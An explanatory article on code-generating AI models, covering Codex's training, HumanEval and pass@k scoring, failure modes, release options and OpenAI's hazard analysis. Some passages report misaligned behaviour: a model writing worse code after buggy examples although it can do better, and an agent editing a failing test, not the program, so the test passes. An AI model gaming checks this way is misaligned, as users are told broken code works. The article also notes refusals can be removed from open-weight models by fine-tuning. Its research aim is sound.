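# Code-generating AI models: what they can do, the security risks, and why access to them has been restricted

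## What code models are and what can go wrong with them

A code model is a language model that writes program code, either from a description in ordinary words or from the code already on the screen. The best-known early example is Codex, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2021. Codex powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub is the website where programmers keep much of the world's public code. By 2026, such models could carry out whole programming tasks, and more than five million people a week used OpenAI's coding agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The ability to write code also creates security risks. A model can write code with security flaws that the user didn't ask for, and it can help people who want to damage other people's systems. In 2021 and 2026, developers responded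 by limiting access to selected users.

### How predicting text produces programs

A language model is a large mathematical function. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Engineers call these pieces tokens, and a token may be a short word, part of a longer one, a bracket or a run of spaces. To write something, software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, over and over. The probability of a whole text of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

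$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(x_1)\cdot P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

Training sets the function's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, of which there are often billions. Developers run the model over existing text and adjust the weights to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. Formally, they minimise the sum of −log *P* over all the tokens, where *P* is that probability. They do not program in any rules of English grammar or of programming languages.

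Programs are a fairly regular kind of text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), the paper that introduced Codex, cites 2012 work that found code more predictable than natural language. For example, if a function begins `def area(width, height):` and continues with `return`, the most likely next tokens are `width * height`, because in many existing programs the names in the first line reappear in the result. To predict well across millions of files, a model has to learn that open brackets get closed, that variables keep their names, and that something called `area` probably multiplies.

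The same mechanism lets a model write code from a description. Programmers often put a short explanation, called a docstring in Python, at the top of a function, and the code comes after it. Chen and colleagues give this habit as the reason Codex could turn descriptions into code. Getting Codex to describe existing code was harder, because files seldom put code before its description.

This procedure does not run or check the program. Probable code is often correct, but not always. A mistake that is common in the training files is also probable, so the model can reproduce it. The same request can also produce different programs on different tries, because the output depends partly on chance.

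Newer models get further training after they learn to predict code. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the agent in *Introducing Codex* (2025), by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This shifts the model from writing probable code towards writing code that scores well, which is an improvement to the extent that the score measures what users need.

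### From finishing a line to finishing a task

Code completion is the oldest of the common uses. As a person types, the model suggests the next line or lines, which the person can accept with a keystroke or ignore. The tool has to pick one suggestion and, as Chen and colleagues note, has no tests for choosing among candidates, so the person has to check the code.

A user can also ask for a whole function, such as one to "return the average of these temperatures, leaving out missing readings". A unit test can check the function automatically by running it on an input for which the tester knows the right answer and comparing the result with that answer. Code that passes its tests has functional correctness, meaning that it does what the user asked in the cases tested. It may still fail in other cases. For example, a function that passes a test on a normal week of temperatures may fail on a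 week in which every reading is missing.

A coding agent is given a goal rather than a gap in code to fill, and it works in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file. The surrounding software runs the command and adds its output to the text, and the model continues from there. In OpenAI's 2025 version, each task ran in its own isolated cloud environment, loaded with the user's repository (the collection of a project's files). The agent could read and edit those files and run tests. It typically worked for one to thirty minutes, then returned its finished changes with logs of what it had run. OpenAI still called it essential for users to review all agent-written code by hand before running it.

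That review differs from glancing at a suggested line because the changes may span many files and the user may not have watched the work. An agent also acts, so its errors can delete a file, whereas a completion tool can only suggest a bad line. This makes it important to consider how much the agent can access. OpenAI launched its agent without internet access during tasks and began letting users turn on that access eighteen days later.

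### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the tools that look for them

Suppose the treasurer of a sports club asks a code model for a program to encrypt the membership list. The model writes one that uses a cipher cryptographers broke long ago. The program still passes every test, because it scrambles the file and the right password restores it.

The program nevertheless has a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use, in this case to read the list without the password. An exploit is the program or series of steps that actually recovers the names and addresses. A vulnerability can exist in software for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and finding a vulnerability is a different skill from building an exploit. The difference matters for judging code models because defenders need to find flaws as much as attackers do.

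The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Each type has a number. The treasurer's problem is CWE-327, use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. A separate list, called CVE, covers individual cases, such as a flaw in one version of one product. Researchers can use CWE numbers to count the same type of mistake across many programs and models.

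Much of that counting relies on static analysis, which checks the text of code for flaws without running it. An analyser with a rule against the outdated cipher will find it in the treasurer's program almost at once, and in ten thousand others within a day. But it can only check for what its rules describe. It may raise a false alarm over a program that uses the old cipher only to open old archives. And if the club has decided that only the treasurer may see home addresses, a general-purpose analyser can't flag code that shows them to everyone, because none of its rules cover the club's decision. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of security than it may seem, and warnings still need to be checked.

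### Three kinds of harm

The treasurer's program is an example of insecure code, which is code with a vulnerability that its user did not ask for. Everyone involved is honest, but harm occurs because the code looks right and the user has no reason, or no training, to check further. Chen and colleagues call this over-reliance and expected novices to be especially prone to it. It helps to have another person review the code, to run an analyser on it, or to use a model that produces code with stronger ciphers.

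A user who asks for malicious code, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, knows what the program is for. The model often can't tell. For example, a program that gives every file in a folder a random name could shuffle holiday photographs for a slide show, or make a flatmate's essay hard to find the night before it is due. The code is the same in both cases, and the request may well be too, so it is difficult to decide when a model should refuse. When OpenAI trained codex-1 to refuse requests for malicious software, it noted that some legitimate work, such as low-level engineering on an operating system's kernel (its core), uses techniques that also appear in malware. A model that refuses too readily obstructs people who build and defend systems, but one that refuses too little helps people who attack them. Making the model better at programming doesn't solve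 this problem, because it helps dishonest users too.

The third harm is misalignment, which is distinct from both overlooked flaws and misuse by customers. Chen and colleagues informally define a system as misaligned if there is some task that people want it to do, and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it. The quotation marks are theirs, and the definition doesn't require the system to have wishes. They call a system that lacks the ability incompetent rather than misaligned.

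A code model can repeat mistakes in a program it is asked to extend. For example, the existing functions in a teacher's gradebook program might all skip the last pupil on the list. When the teacher asks for a function to find the highest mark, the model writes one that skips the last pupil too, although it writes the function correctly in an empty file. In the text the model learned from, faulty code tends to be followed by more faulty code, so the model continues the pattern. Agents can fail in a related way. An agent told to make a failing test pass may change the test instead of fixing the program, so the test passes but the user's program is still broken.

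To show that a model is misaligned, an observer needs evidence that it failed and that it could have done better. The treasurer's old cipher was a sign of misalignment if the model writes modern encryption whenever somebody mentions security, and of incompetence if it never does. Making models more capable should fix the incompetence but won't necessarily fix the misalignment.

### Forms of release, from closed to open

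Restricting access mainly addresses malicious use. A treasurer in a developer's small trial gets the same outdated cipher as anyone else would. The restriction helps honest users indirectly, because fewer of them receive the bad code before the developer notices and corrects the model.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options for releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and distinguishes where the model runs from who may use it. As long as the model runs on servers the developer controls, users reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it requests. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor activity, and revoke access. This arrangement is usually called *structured access*, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model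 (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane.

Internal use is the most closed form of access. Only the developer's staff run the model, and the developer can inspect, retrain or delete it at will. Outsiders may not know it exists. Even an unreleased model can introduce insecure code into the developer's own software, because staff use it in their work. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's team used early versions of the model to debug its own training and manage its deployment.

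In a limited beta, which OpenAI also called a private beta, the developer admits applicants one by one or in batches. OpenAI (2021) released Codex this way, reviewing applications and expanding access in steps. The developer can see who sends which requests, change the model or its filters for everyone at once, remove a single user, or end the trial. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group, partly because the provider can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption. But Solaiman points out that the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their passwords or screens.

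Under trusted access, a developer gives verified users a model, or one function of a model, that it withholds from others. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying customers in February 2026, its systems could automatically send requests that looked like cybersecurity risks to an older model, and people doing security research could apply for full access. The developer sees the same things as in a beta, but knows more about who the verified users are. It can also remove their extra abilities without closing their ordinary accounts.

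General availability means that anyone who signs up and accepts the terms may use the model. The developer can still keep records, limit requests, block accounts and replace the model. But with millions of users, it must leave most monitoring to automated systems, and it knows little about why any one person signed up. It can also withdraw the model. 9to5Mac, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-5.4 on 23 July 2026, after a successor had come out. Honest users also lose access to a retired model and can no longer repeat earlier experiments on it.

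The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download and run. It cannot see what people do with their copies, and although it can publish an improved version, it cannot alter or recall the copies already downloaded. The *gpt-oss model card*, which OpenAI published with open-weight models, states that determined attackers could remove the model's refusals through further training, and that OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training data and source code.

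Releasing a model's weights openly differs from the other steps because nobody can undo it, and it is not always deliberate. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with a hosted version in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked after twelve days. Openness does have benefits. Outside researchers can examine a downloadable model far more thoroughly than one behind an interface, and keeping models closed lets a few large companies decide who benefits. Solaiman treats each position on the scale as a trade-off between the benefits of openness and control over misuse.

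### The several meanings of "Codex"

The name "Codex" has caused a good deal of confusion because OpenAI has used it for several products. In 2021 it meant a family of code models, which OpenAI deprecated (marked for retirement) in March 2023. In April 2025 the company reused the name for Codex CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A month later it released a cloud agent called simply Codex, which Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) announced as the old name in a new form. Codex CLI is open source, so anyone may read and change the agent's program, but that does not make the models it uses open-weight. The models it launched with, o3 and o4-mini, stayed on OpenAI's servers.

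OpenAI then began using the name Codex for models again. It released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) described that model as "available in Codex", using the name for both the model and the product. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026. GPT-5.4, a general model, took on the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex but not the Codex name, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* lists Codex among the places where customers could use it. Since July 2026, Codex has also been part of the ChatGPT desktop app, alongside Chat and Work, and OpenAI (2026) has since offered a model called Terra in Work and Codex but not in Chat.

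The date of a text is usually the best guide to which "Codex" it refers to. Measurements of "Codex" from 2021 or 2022 concern the original models and are not evidence about the agent that now has the name.

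## Codex in 2021: how it was built, tested and limited

In the Codex paper, which OpenAI published on 7 July 2021, Chen and colleagues asked whether a language model could write working Python functions from short descriptions. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 could already write simple programs this way, although nobody had trained it specifically to write code. The paper reports tests of research models. GitHub Copilot ran on a separate production version, so the results are a good guide to the early product but not a direct test of it.

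### Training on public Python code

In May 2020 Chen and colleagues collected the training data from 54 million public GitHub repositories, taking every distinct Python file smaller than one megabyte, 179 GB in all. They reduced this to 159 GB by removing files that a program had probably generated, files with long lines (more than 100 characters on average, or more than 1,000 in any one line) and files with few letters or digits.

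OpenAI started with GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text, and trained them further on Python files, a process called fine-tuning. This training covered 100 billion tokens. The team expected the earlier training to help because users would describe their programs in English. To their surprise, it didn't improve the final models, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. They still started from the GPT models because doing so made training faster.

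Python marks the structure of a program by indenting lines, so its files contain many spaces, and GPT-3's tokens represented long runs of spaces inefficiently. For Codex, Chen and colleagues added tokens that each stand for a run of a certain length, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

Larger models predicted code better, and the improvement followed a regular curve. If *N* is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the tokens), the loss on Python files kept out of training was roughly

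$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{5.92\times 10^{7}}\right)^{-0.13}$$

The loss is the average of −log *P* per token, so lower is better. A model ten times as large has a loss about 26% lower, because 10 to the power −0.13 is about 0.74. The loss measures only how well the model predicts tokens, so the team needed a different test to find out whether the programs worked.

### Why a program has to be run

Researchers had usually scored generated code by comparing it with a reference answer, often using BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts short sequences of words the two texts share. This works badly for programs because there are many ways to write a correct one, and a small change can break it. Suppose the reference answer calculates an area by returning `width * height`. An answer that returns `width + height` differs by only one character but is wrong. An answer that uses a loop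 to add `width` to a total `height` times is correct for whole numbers, but looks very different from the reference.

Chen and colleagues checked this on their own results by comparing the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect answers to four randomly chosen problems. The two sets overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. A model could therefore improve its BLEU score without writing more programs that work.

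OpenAI judged Codex by functional correctness, as programmers do when they test new code before adding it to a project. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems written for this purpose. Each problem has the first line of a function, a docstring, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The model receives the first line and the docstring and writes the rest of the function. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

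The team wrote the problems by hand because the training data came from GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. More than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Writing new problems reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers, though someone may already have published similar ones.

The problems vary widely in difficulty. When the task was to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, 90% of the largest Codex model's programs were correct. For a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions, 17% were correct. In a third problem, the model was given a function that scrambles text by rotating groups of three letters and had to write one that unscrambles it, and 0.5% of its attempts worked.

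Running thousands of programs that nobody has read is risky, so Chen and colleagues ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept the programs away from the host computer's files and blocked nearly all network connections.

### Estimating pass@k

A model can fail a problem on one try and solve it on the next, so the score depends on how many tries it gets. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes all the tests of a problem. The obvious way to measure it is to generate *k* programs per problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and used this formula:

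$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of programs generated for a problem, *c* is the number that pass all its tests, and *k* is the number of tries being scored, which can't exceed *n*. $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* programs that all fail. The ratio $\binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$ is therefore the chance that a random selection of *k* contains no working program, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the selection contains at least one. If fewer than *k* programs fail, every selection must include a working one, so the value for that problem is 1. The 𝔼 means an average over all the problems.

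Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and one works, so *n* = 10 and *c* = 1. For *k* = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five programs, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them leave out the working one. The estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50, as expected, because a random half of the programs has an even chance of including the working one.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, gives a lower estimate because it is based on putting each program back before drawing the next. One program in ten works, so each try fails with probability 0.9 and all five fail with probability 0.9⁵, which gives 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. The same failing program can be drawn more than once, so five draws cover only about 4.1 different programs on average, while the first formula is always based on five different ones.

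The gap also matters at the paper's sample size of 200 programs per problem. If one of them works, the proper estimate of pass@100 is 0.50, while the simpler formula gives 0.39.

The first formula can be proved right on average. Suppose each program works with probability *p*, independently of the others, so the true value of pass@k for the problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The fraction in the formula is the share of all possible selections of *k* programs in which every program fails. Each selection has probability (1 − *p*)^*k* of failing completely, so the share that fails completely is also (1 − *p*)^*k* on average, even though the selections overlap. Subtracting this average from 1 gives the true value.

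The simpler formula replaces *p* with the observed rate *c*/*n*. That rate is correct on average, but raising 1 − *c*/*n* to a power above 1 is nonlinear, and the result is too high on average. The formula therefore overstates the chance of failure and understates pass@k.

Scores also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. For one medium-sized Codex model, a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single try and 0.8 was best for a hundred. A higher temperature makes the tries more varied, which helps when only one of the hundred has to work.

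This approach suits short functions because extra tries cost little. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), it does not carry over to agents that edit whole repositories, where each attempt is long and expensive.

### What the models solved

Chen and colleagues report that the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems when it generated one program per problem. The table gives their figures for the share of problems solved with 1, 10 and 100 programs.

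| Model | 1 program | 10 programs | 100 programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT models, up to 12 billion parameters | about 0% | – | about 0% |
| Tabnine, largest free model | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | 37.7% | – | 77.5% |

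The paper's abstract gives two slightly lower figures: 70.2% for Codex with 100 programs, which is the number people usually quote, and 11.4% for GPT-J with one. The abstract also says that GPT-3 solved 0%, but that result is for GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters, and the largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Tabnine was a commercial code completion tool, and GPT-Neo and GPT-J were open models from outside OpenAI. About 8% of the text GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on was code from GitHub. That was enough for them to do much better than the ordinary GPT models, but a Codex model with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters did about as well as GPT-J. The kind of training text therefore mattered more than size on this test, although larger Codex models did better than smaller ones trained on the same files.

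Chen and colleagues built Codex-S to match the training more closely to the task of writing a function from a description. Python files on GitHub include settings, scripts and stored data, most of which has little to do with that task. The team therefore collected about 10,000 problems from programming contest and interview practice websites. They made about 40,000 more from open-source projects by running each project's own tests and recording every function's inputs and outputs. They then had Codex try each problem 100 times and dropped any problem that no attempt passed, as too unclear or too hard.

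Fine-tuning on the remaining data raised the model's score from 28.8% to 37.7% when it generated one program per problem. Across model sizes, the average gain was 6.5 percentage points with one program per problem and 15.1 with a hundred. Some of that improvement may be specific to HumanEval-style problems, since the extra training used the same format.

### Choosing one program out of a hundred

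Codex-S found a working program for 77.5% of the problems when it had 100 tries, about twice its score with one try. Chen and colleagues called repeated sampling "surprisingly effective", and the result shows that the model could solve many problems that it usually got wrong. They also compared repeated sampling to the way programmers try something and then fix it. The comparison is loose, because Codex started each attempt from scratch, without learning from earlier failures.

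The score also depends on having a way to pick out the working program. In the experiment, HumanEval's tests did this. Code completion has no such tests, and its user doesn't want to read a hundred versions of a function. The unscrambling problem had a success rate of 0.5%, so a set of 100 programs has about a 39% chance of containing a correct one. A user would have to check 200 programs, on average, to find a correct one.

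Chen and colleagues looked for a way to choose without tests. The best they found was to take the program with the highest mean log-probability:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(x_i \mid \text{the prompt and } x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *m* is the number of tokens in the program and $x_i$ is the *i*-th of them. In effect, this picks the program whose tokens the model found least surprising. It solved 44.5% of the problems with Codex-S, better than a single try but far below 77.5%. For about a third of HumanEval, in other words, a working program was there among the hundred and the rule picked a broken one. Adding up the log-probabilities without dividing by *m* could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Every extra token lowers the sum, which favours short programs whether or not they work.

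They also trained a model called Codex-D to do the reverse task and write a docstring for existing code. They wanted to use it to choose the program from which Codex-D could best recover the original request. This worked better than choosing at random, but not better than choosing by mean log-probability. The team graded ten of Codex-D's docstrings per problem by hand and accepted 20.3%, so it was a fairly weak way to judge programs. Some of the docstrings reflected what programmers write on GitHub, such as "I just found this function online".

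Checking programs against a few tests can raise Codex's score substantially. APPS, a harder collection of contest-style problems, includes three worked examples in each problem description. On its introductory problems, Codex solved 4.1% with one try. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that got the three examples right and picked one of these, the score rose to 22.8%. Perfect selection from the 1,000 would have given 25.0%, so a user who can supply three examples and generate 1,000 programs gets most of the benefit of perfect selection. On the hardest problems, the same method reached only 3.0%, because Codex hardly ever wrote a working solution.

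Some incorrect programs could pass HumanEval's original tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded HumanEval to an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times the original number. They had ChatGPT write difficult inputs, generated many variations automatically, and compared each program's output with that of a corrected reference solution. One program by ChatGPT was supposed to return the items shared by two lists in sorted order. It sorted the items but then converted them to a form that doesn't preserve order, and the original tests were too simple to reveal the mistake.

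Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and nearly every score fell. With one program per problem, GPT-4 went from 88.4% to 76.2% and GPT-J from 11.3% to 9.5%. The largest relative drop was 19.3% with one randomly sampled program per problem and 28.9% with a hundred, as one would expect if each extra program is another chance for a wrong one to pass. They also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One, a function for checking dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets.

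Codex was not among the 26 models, so its corrected score is unknown, but it would probably have fallen too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports from experiments on the expanded HumanEval that weaker models are more likely than stronger ones to write programs that pass the original tests and fail the fuller set, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicates the pattern. Codex was weak compared with the models in those experiments. Its published 70.2% is best read as the share of problems for which it could pass a handful of tests at least once in a hundred tries, which is probably higher than the share it could solve correctly.

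### Where Codex failed

HumanEval problems are short, so Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on longer requests. They wrote 13 simple instructions for changing a piece of text, such as "convert the string to lowercase" or "remove every third character from the string", each of which takes about one line of Python. They then strung several together into a single request. Each added instruction cut the share of correct programs by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, Codex would succeed at a five-step request between 16 and 81 times less often than at a one-step request. A human programmer who can combine two such steps can generally combine ten, so the result suggests that Codex had not learned a general method for following instructions in sequence.

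Codex could also fail to match operations to the right variables. In one example, the docstring called for a function that would add 3 to *y*, subtract 4 from both *x* and *w*, and then return the product of *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. Codex's code calculated *y* + 3 and *x* − 4 but used neither result. It returned *z* times *w* without subtracting 4 from *w*. With *x* = 6, *y* = 2, *z* = 3 and *w* = 5, the right answer is 2 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 30, but the function returns 15. The code runs without an error and looks plausible at a glance, so a user could easily miss the mistake.

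Other failures were easier to notice. Codex sometimes wrote code that broke Python's grammar, or used functions and variables that did not exist anywhere in the project. A program usually stops with an error when it reaches an invented name.

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) described a separate set of tests of Codex's broader abilities. They argued that existing evaluations measured the complexity of the finished code when they should have measured the complexity of the request. They borrowed categories from formal specification, the practice of describing in precise logic what a system must do, and tested Codex on requests in each category.

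Codex did well with two or three related variables and struggled with four or more, which fits the example above. It could usually follow a simple rule, such as never dividing by zero, or stop a loop at the right time. It was good at generating random numbers and writing the routine parts of programs that train machine learning models. It tended to handle harder requests if they were common exercises, but to fail on unusual ones, even short ones. Changing a single word in the request sometimes determined whether the code was correct.

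Codex produced no correct solution to any request that required coordinating concurrent operations, which run at the same time and can interfere with each other. For example, if two customers try to book the last seat on a bus at the same moment, a program that checks that the seat is free for both customers before recording either booking will sell it twice. To prevent this, the program must check and book the seat in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that Codex's main training languages, Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Ruby, are not the usual choice for such systems, so a lack of good examples may partly explain the failures.

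Codex also failed when a request called for a whole system. It worked best on a single function or module (one file or unit of a program), and struggled to decide how to divide a program into modules and make them work together. Requirements like those for an aircraft were far beyond its ability. The only hint of broader ability was that it occasionally wrote a small helper function that nobody had asked for. Khlaaf and colleagues also reported that Codex used libraries (collections of ready-made code) without loading them first.

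These findings are less exact than the HumanEval scores because Khlaaf and colleagues report what they observed in each category without pass rates, and an expert had to interpret the outputs. Several of the researchers had also worked on the original Codex paper, so OpenAI was examining its own model. Still, the failures agree with those in the measured experiments, and developers rarely have reason to exaggerate their own product's weaknesses. OpenAI used the results to judge which harms Codex could cause.

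Chen and colleagues also acknowledged that Codex learned inefficiently. Its training data contained hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than a programmer sees in a career, yet they expected a strong student to solve more of HumanEval after one introductory course.

HumanEval has since become too easy to separate the best models. OpenAI's *simple-evals* score table lists its 2025 model o4-mini at 99.3% on the highest setting, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites HumanEval as a test on which the top systems score almost the same.

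## OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

The weaknesses of Codex also limited the harm it could do, so OpenAI considered them when it assessed the danger of releasing the model. The company carried out a hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists possible harms and ranks them by severity and probability. Chen and colleagues reported the main findings in July 2021, in the same paper as the HumanEval scores. OpenAI published the full method on 25 July 2022 in a paper by Khlaaf and colleagues, who used the Codex API as their main example. They adapted the method from *System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard for military equipment.

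### How the team rated a hazard

Engineers usually understand a system before they analyse its hazards. With a lift, for example, they know how much it can carry and which parts wear out. Nobody understood Codex that well, so Khlaaf and colleagues first tested its abilities, then used the results to estimate how likely each harm was.

They then looked for hazards from six sources: uses of the model, misalignment, product design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. Besides security flaws, the hazards they listed included code with built-in assumptions about gender, uncertainty over who is liable when the model reproduces licensed code, and the loss of programming jobs.

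The next step was to give each hazard a severity from 1 to 4:

- Category 1, catastrophic, covers death, permanent total disability, the loss of a system and irreversible damage to the environment.
- Category 2, critical, covers harm that could put several people in hospital, and errors with serious consequences for many people.
- Category 3, major, covers an injury, or serious errors that affect only a few people.
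- Category 4, minor, covers harm with no long-term effects.

The military standard also ranks accidents by cost, and a loss of $10 million or more counts as catastrophic. Khlaaf and colleagues left out the dollar amounts and added harms that a language model could cause with words, such as manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination.

Probability runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Together, the two ratings form a hazard risk index such as 2B, and a table converts the index into a decision:

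| Probability | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
| B Probable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| C Occasional | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D Remote | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
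| E Improbable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must stop operations and fix the problem at once. If it is undesirable, upper management decides whether to accept it. The military standard's own table places 2D, 3A and 3C one risk level lower.

Finally, the team chooses controls and rates the hazard again. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing controls by a principle from British safety law, that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. This means weighing the safety a control adds against its cost.

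### Faulty code that leads to more faulty code

Khlaaf and colleagues published three worked examples. In one, a programmer uses Copilot to improve a program that already contains a bug, which the programmer may not know about. Copilot adds code with further defects, which put the users' security and privacy at risk.

Chen and colleagues tested whether Codex writes worse code when its prompt contains subtle bugs. They took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave Codex other problems to solve, each preceded by three example solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct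 examples, Chen and colleagues concluded that it was misaligned rather than incompetent.

Khlaaf and colleagues rated the hazard 2B, a rating that means the risk is unacceptable. They proposed controls consisting of static analysis and other security tools, further training to block harmful suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. They estimated that these would reduce the probability from B to C. The severity stayed at 2, which makes sense because a vulnerability that gets past the controls does as much damage as before. The new rating, 2C, is still undesirable, so upper management still had to decide whether to accept the risk.

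Biased code received the same ratings, 2B before controls and 2C after. For example, when Chen and colleagues asked Codex to complete a function called `gender`, it often assumed there were only two genders. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the distribution of such harm also matters. One group may suffer most of it, and a rating like 2B can't show this.

The third hazard is that someone uses a code model to build part of an aircraft or weapons system, giving a malicious group abilities that normally only states have. People could die, so the severity is 1. But Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code, so the team rated the probability E. A 1E risk is acceptable once management has reviewed it, so this hazard is less urgent than faulty code, rated 2B, even though its worst outcome is far more serious.

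This rating depends on the model's limited abilities. If a stronger model raised the probability to D, the risk would become undesirable, and at C it would be unacceptable. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore called for continuous evaluation of Codex's abilities for as long as it was in use.

OpenAI proposed controlling this hazard by limiting the number of requests and the generation of helper functions, and expected these limits to change the rating from 1E to 3E. This is odd, because the limits would make a weapon harder to build but no less deadly once built. The probability rating was already at the bottom of the scale, so only the severity rating could fall. Both 1E and 3E lead to the same decision.

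### Over-reliance

Chen and colleagues describe over-reliance as one of the main risks of using code models in practice. Khlaaf and colleagues informally call it "falling asleep at the wheel" and don't limit it to novices. A developer who lets the model write a program's comments and documentation may miss safety-relevant details that they would have noticed if they had written them by hand. A badly designed interface makes this worse if it makes the model seem more reliable than it is.

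Over-reliance can also affect the choice of packages, the ready-made components programmers add to their code. Chen and colleagues expected some users to start treating Codex as a search engine, asking it for a machine learning package instead of comparing the options. But Codex may omit packages released after its training data was collected, and it can recommend outdated methods.

Warning users about a model's limits is much easier than keeping them alert. Chen and colleagues wrote that researchers would need experiments to find out what works across different levels of experience, interfaces and tasks. They also warned that better models could make the problem worse through automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. A programmer who finds a mistake in only one of every 500 suggestions will probably stop checking them.

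A code model can also save less time than it seems to. Chen and colleagues note that if programmers use it to produce more code of lower quality, the work may move from writing code to reviewing and testing it.

### Tests of malicious use

OpenAI also tested whether Codex would help attackers, who might range from people with little skill to well-funded, organised groups. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry" for malware. It was poor at writing complete malicious programs, but it could write pieces of code that might go into one. Overall, they judged that it gave attackers no advantage over conventional tools.

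Chen and colleagues saw one possible exception: a more capable model might help attackers produce malware that keeps changing its form. Many antivirus programs recognise malware by comparing it with known samples, and a code model can write many different programs that do the same thing. The researchers thought that limits on requests and monitoring for abuse could manage this risk in the near term.

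Codex was worse than even simple static analysis tools at finding vulnerabilities, and the team found no case in which it gave better or faster results. It was therefore of little use to either attackers or defenders looking for flaws.

Codex had no advantage over ordinary language models for phishing, in which an attacker tricks people with a deceptive message. This comparison shows that training on code did not increase the risk of phishing, but not how large that risk is, since ordinary language models can write persuasive messages too.

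The tests found a risk from misspelled package names. Attackers sometimes publish a harmful package under a name that closely resembles a popular one, hoping that programmers will mistype. Codex rarely suggested a harmful or vulnerable package on its own, but if the user had begun to type a misspelled name, it could complete the name instead of correcting it.

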